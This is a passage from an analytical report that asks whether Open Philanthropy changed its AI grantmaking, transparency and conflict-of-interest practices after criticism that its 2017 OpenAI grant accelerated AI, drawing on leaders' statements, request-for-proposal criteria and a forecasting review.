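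Berger also had little to do with the early AI grants, since he has spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, and he may feel that Karnofsky should explain the OpenAI grant. Berger did take some of the blame for Wytham Abbey, which also belonged to Karnofsky's side of the organisation, but he was co-chief executive by 2021. He wasn't in charge in 2017, so he has no similar failure of his own to admit. He could still give the organisation's view of the OpenAI grant, just as he praises early AI bets that were not his.

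Alternatively, he may see no general lesson in it, since Open Philanthropy expected that most grants wouldn't yield one. That expectation is sensible for grants that merely achieved nothing, but less so for one that may have done harm.

Berger may also think that funders owe the public less explanation than their critics believe. In July 2026 he debated Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and therefore deserves scrutiny. According to the transcript, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger thought Reich's standard of public justification was too strong and left too little room for individual freedom. They were discussing whether big philanthropy is legitimate in a democracy, not whether a funder should report its mistakes. Still, someone with Berger's view could consider the letters voluntary and feel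 no duty to use them to answer every criticism.

The simplest explanation may be that he thinks the AI grants did more good than harm, or agrees with Moskovitz that the OpenAI money had basically no effect on how fast AI developed. Either view would leave him with nothing to regret, and he could state either one in a sentence or two.

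## Has Open Philanthropy changed its practices as a result?

Open Philanthropy gives far more money to technical safety research than it did in 2017, decides on some grants faster, and publishes less about most of its grants. This section covers the changes that could count as a response to its critics. We found no statement from anyone at the organisation linking any of these changes to the concern that its own grants had sped up AI.

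| Date | What changed | Reason given at the time | Tied to AI acceleration? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | No more detailed write-ups of every grant | High cost, few useful reactions, risks in controversial areas | No, and it came before the OpenAI grant |
| March 2018 | No more in-depth published review of each grant | One risky grant's result teaches little | No |
| June 2022 | Scores published for staff predictions | To learn from past forecasts | No |
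| June 2024 | Good Ventures leaves some smaller causes | Its leaders' limited time and energy | No |
| Early 2025 | Open call for technical safety proposals | Better models make safety experiments more useful | No |
| 2025 | Faster approval for grants under that call | To let the team move faster | No |
| 2025 | Technical safety grants rise from $46 million to $157 million | Money and talent now hold the field back | No |
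| October 2025 | Good Ventures reopens some of the causes it had left | None given | No |

### More money for technical safety

The $157 million went out in more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. Berger explained that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical. Researchers now had useful approaches to try, and mostly lacked funding and people.

Before the increase, Peter Favaloro, who was building a new team to make these grants, gave a more mundane reason for the low spending. He wrote on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers, partly because it had trouble hiring technical ones. Staff looking for opportunities they had missed were also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

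Both explanations are about having spent too little. Someone who thought the OpenAI grant had sped up AI might also want to spend more on safety to compensate, so the increase is compatible with Open Philanthropy having drawn that conclusion. But a funder that had never considered acceleration would probably have increased its safety spending too.

The people in charge had also changed. Favaloro took over the technical grants from Ajeya Cotra in late 2024, after a failed search for a senior outsider. Emily Oehlsen, the new president, began overseeing all the AI work in March 2025. Berger noted that, apart from himself and Oehlsen, the leadership team was entirely different from a year before. Hardly anyone now in charge had a part in the OpenAI grant, so it is harder to attribute the new approach to the same people learning from experience.

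### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of research. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. For a small grant, a fuller proposal and a short video call would usually be enough.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sets no rule on research that might make AI more capable and doesn't ask applicants to consider whether theirs would. It tells people they can apply for money to start a university laboratory even if they might go into industry instead. This was meant to encourage applicants who were unsure of their plans, but staff evidently didn't see a possible move to industry as a reason for caution.

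Some of the detailed criteria would steer money away from work that mainly improves commercial products. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the research areas, asked for studies of models that competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid. Staff didn't want studies of models that merely make things up or misunderstand a request, because they expected developers to fix such mistakes as models improved. Proposals for making models do more of their reasoning in readable text also had to go beyond what companies already had an incentive to do.

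Staff justified the criteria by saying that companies would solve the other problems anyway. That is a reason to avoid wasting money on those problems, not a concern about acceleration, but a funder with that concern could have written the same criteria and made many of the same grants.

Elsewhere in the guide, staff welcomed research that could make models better. They wanted methods for bringing out a model's full ability during testing, so that testers wouldn't underestimate it. They added that strong versions could improve a model after training, for instance by finding and removing the parts of its internal settings that are only "noise", but they attached no warning to this.

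Staff also observed that good benchmarks of AI capabilities both measure progress and set clear targets for future work on capabilities. Critics of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants had complained about the target-setting, but staff mentioned it as a success to copy, because they wanted similar targets for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. So they understood how a benchmark can speed up a field, and the lack of a rule was probably not an oversight.

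There are reasonable objections to such a rule. Almost any research that helps people understand or control a model could also help someone improve it, so a strict ban would exclude much of the work the call was meant to fund. Applicants might also learn to play down the commercial uses of their work. But Open Philanthropy could easily have asked applicants on the form who else could use their results and whether they planned to publish them.

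A second call in 2025 came closer to what the critics wanted. Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for harder tests of abilities relevant to global catastrophes, better testing methods, and more access to models for outside testers. Developers have less commercial use for such tests than for the disputed benchmarks of software engineering and office work. But on its page for the call, Coefficient Giving explained that existing tests of dangerous abilities were inadequate and that new ones had to stay difficult as models improved. The critics may have influenced the narrower focus, but these reasons are enough to explain it.

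### Faster decisions

Berger said in his 2026 letter that other teams were considering a quicker approval process like the one for the technical safety call. He also wanted to give staff lower in the organisation more freedom to decide, and to shorten investigations of "lower-risk grants". He didn't say which steps the technical safety team had dropped.

Speed makes sense if AI is advancing as fast as Berger believes, and a typical grant under the call is tiny beside the $30 million for OpenAI. But it matters whether by risk he means wasting money or doing harm, because a quick check that is good enough to catch waste could easily miss harm. The complaint about the Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, which cost only about half a million dollars, had little to do with the price.

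Open Philanthropy also spent 2025 preparing for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive very soon. Claire Zabel, who leads that effort, was building a team and sorting through projects that might help. Berger treated the speed of AI as something the organisation must forecast and prepare for, and did not discuss whether its grants affect that speed.

### General support and conflicts of interest

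The clearest sign that Open Philanthropy had learned from the OpenAI grant would be a decision never again to give unrestricted money to a frontier AI company. The public grants database isn't enough to establish whether it has made such grants since. Berger wrote in 2025 that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and that the organisation might stop maintaining it. Those donors supplied about 15% of the total in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025.

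Even a complete database with no such grant would be hard to interpret, since companies that raise billions from investors have little use for a gift of $30 million. A written policy would be much better evidence, as would a request that the organisation had turned down for this reason. Open Philanthropy let people in industry apply under its 2025 call for better tests, so it had no blanket ban on industry. But that money was for particular projects, which is much easier to control than general support.

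Open Philanthropy became less open about conflicts of interest in 2017, when it stopped publishing most disclosures of personal relationships soon after the OpenAI grant. It could have tightened its internal rules at the same time, for example by barring anyone with close ties to a grantee from leading the investigation, or by having a colleague without such ties review the case. Coefficient Giving later promised to give away its equity in AI companies, but that addresses financial interests rather than personal ties like those between Karnofsky and OpenAI's researchers in 2017.

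### The donors become more involved

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. One was research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. People who followed the changes closely said the causes also included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants in most other areas. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in and had time to engage with.

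This changed who decides which grants to make. Berger wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy, had made this decision, and that he and his staff would face somewhat more constraints. Critics thought "somewhat" understated the change, because Good Ventures had hardly ever refused a recommendation before.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in the same discussion. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust recommendations by default. Each controversial grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had once proposed funding an independent body to choose grants, so that nobody could blame the donors for them. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree that "we are ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions", at least in the eyes of the world.

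A funder applying that principle to the OpenAI grant would have good reason to publish an account of what followed from it. But Moskovitz, the main donor, said he would rather be "less legible", because people in effective altruism used any extra information as a new opening for attack. Judging by this discussion, he became more involved in choosing grants and less willing to explain the choices.

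He did not give AI acceleration as a reason. None of the causes mentioned above helps anyone build more capable AI, so leaving them could not have slowed AI development. He also said that AI safety deserved more of his limited attention, which suggests he still had confidence in that programme as a whole.

Tuna's move from president to chair in early 2025 is weaker evidence of closer involvement, because Berger wrote that her responsibilities would stay the same.

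Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. Berger reported that it was again open to funding research on the moral status of AI, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of conservative work on AI policy and a few smaller areas. He gave no reason for the change and didn't think it was a huge one, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors by then. Republicans had controlled the American government since January, which might explain the interest in conservative work, but that is a guess.

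### What the organisation publishes about its grants

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* that it had published an in-depth account of most grants until September 2016. Criticism of the OpenAI grant cannot have ended that practice, since the grant came six months later.

AI was one of the subjects that prompted the change. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI risk was a good cause, and they still gave only an outline of his thinking. He found that most of the useful criticism came from specialists and little came from general readers. He also feared that some people would see the organisation as alarmist about technology and others would see it as obsessed with technology. These are fair reasons to write less for the public, but doing so gives outsiders less explanation in a field where the organisation could do unusual harm.

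Some EA Forum readers have since complained that a grant of several million dollars may come with only a paragraph of explanation. A defender replied that if Open Philanthropy published its internal analyses, people would pick at small errors and expect staff to answer every one. Others pointed to GiveWell, which publishes detailed spreadsheets, receives plenty of criticism, corrects its mistakes, and seems more trusted as a result. One suggested publishing parts of the grantee's original application, which would take almost no extra work.

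That compromise seems right for most grants. Explanations may also take less time to write now than Karnofsky's 70 hours. Berger reported in 2026 that staff had begun sharing tools built on Anthropic's Claude that help with grant write-ups. He probably meant internal write-ups, but the same tools could help adapt them for the public.

Open Philanthropy has been more open about its forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants by March 2022, of which they had marked 743 as true or false. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

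The staff's average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than guessing. Their probabilities were mostly about right, except that events they had called at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of those. Prieto acknowledged that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and that 487 predictions were overdue for scoring.

Few funders publish anything like this, and it is a good habit. But it can't replace a review of the OpenAI grant, because Prieto gave no separate results for AI grants and his examples are mostly predictions about whether grantees will reach their goals. An investigator could get all of those predictions right without noticing that a grant had sped up AI.

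Predictions about acceleration are also hard to score. If someone had written in 2017 that the grant had a 20% chance of bringing OpenAI's best model forward by six months, nobody could have marked that true or false later, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. "OpenAI will create a for-profit company by 2020" would have been much easier to score, and a wrong answer would have been worth discussing. The effort to improve forecasts wasn't a response to OpenAI either, since Coefficient Giving staff were already looking into the research on forecasting in October 2016.

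The lighter reviews of past grants came after the OpenAI grant, but they made a published review of that grant less likely, and Davis did not present them as a lesson from it.

### How to tell a lesson from a coincidence

The growth in Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2025 is poor evidence that it learned from its grant to OpenAI. That year, models became good enough for more useful safety experiments, and a new team arrived to fund them. Either change could have led to more grants.

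The increase in safety grants is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy has learned a lesson about acceleration. As a rough illustration, suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that it has, and thinks the chance of it tripling its safety grants was 80% if it had learned one and 70% if it hadn't. Seeing the increase should raise that belief to only 33%. A published rule against funding work that speeds up AI would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of such a rule is 40% with a lesson and 5% without, seeing one would raise the belief from 30% to 77%. Seeing none would lower it to 21%, which is modest evidence against a lesson.

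The 21% includes the possibility that Open Philanthropy learned lessons in private. Staff may have concluded years ago, in internal notes, that they should never fund an AI company that way again, and seen no need to announce it. Karnofsky left grantmaking partly because of his ties to Anthropic, which shows that concerns about those ties could affect decisions.

On the other hand, Berger has been quite willing to announce lessons, as he did after Wytham Abbey and the delay on lead poisoning. His silence on acceleration is therefore a little more informative than a more secretive funder's would be.

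Dated internal documents would be the best evidence. A memo from 2019 that read "no more general support for AI companies, because of OpenAI" would settle the question, especially if staff had then turned down a request on those grounds. Timing would also help, because a lesson from OpenAI should have affected grants soon after 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit company, whereas a response to better models would have come several years later. A lesson from OpenAI should also have led to tighter conditions on grants for benchmarks that developers can train on, but no change for research that companies can't use.

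Grantees could supply part of this information without waiting for Open Philanthropy. They know what conditions came with their grants, whether those conditions changed after 2019, and what reasons staff gave for any refusals.
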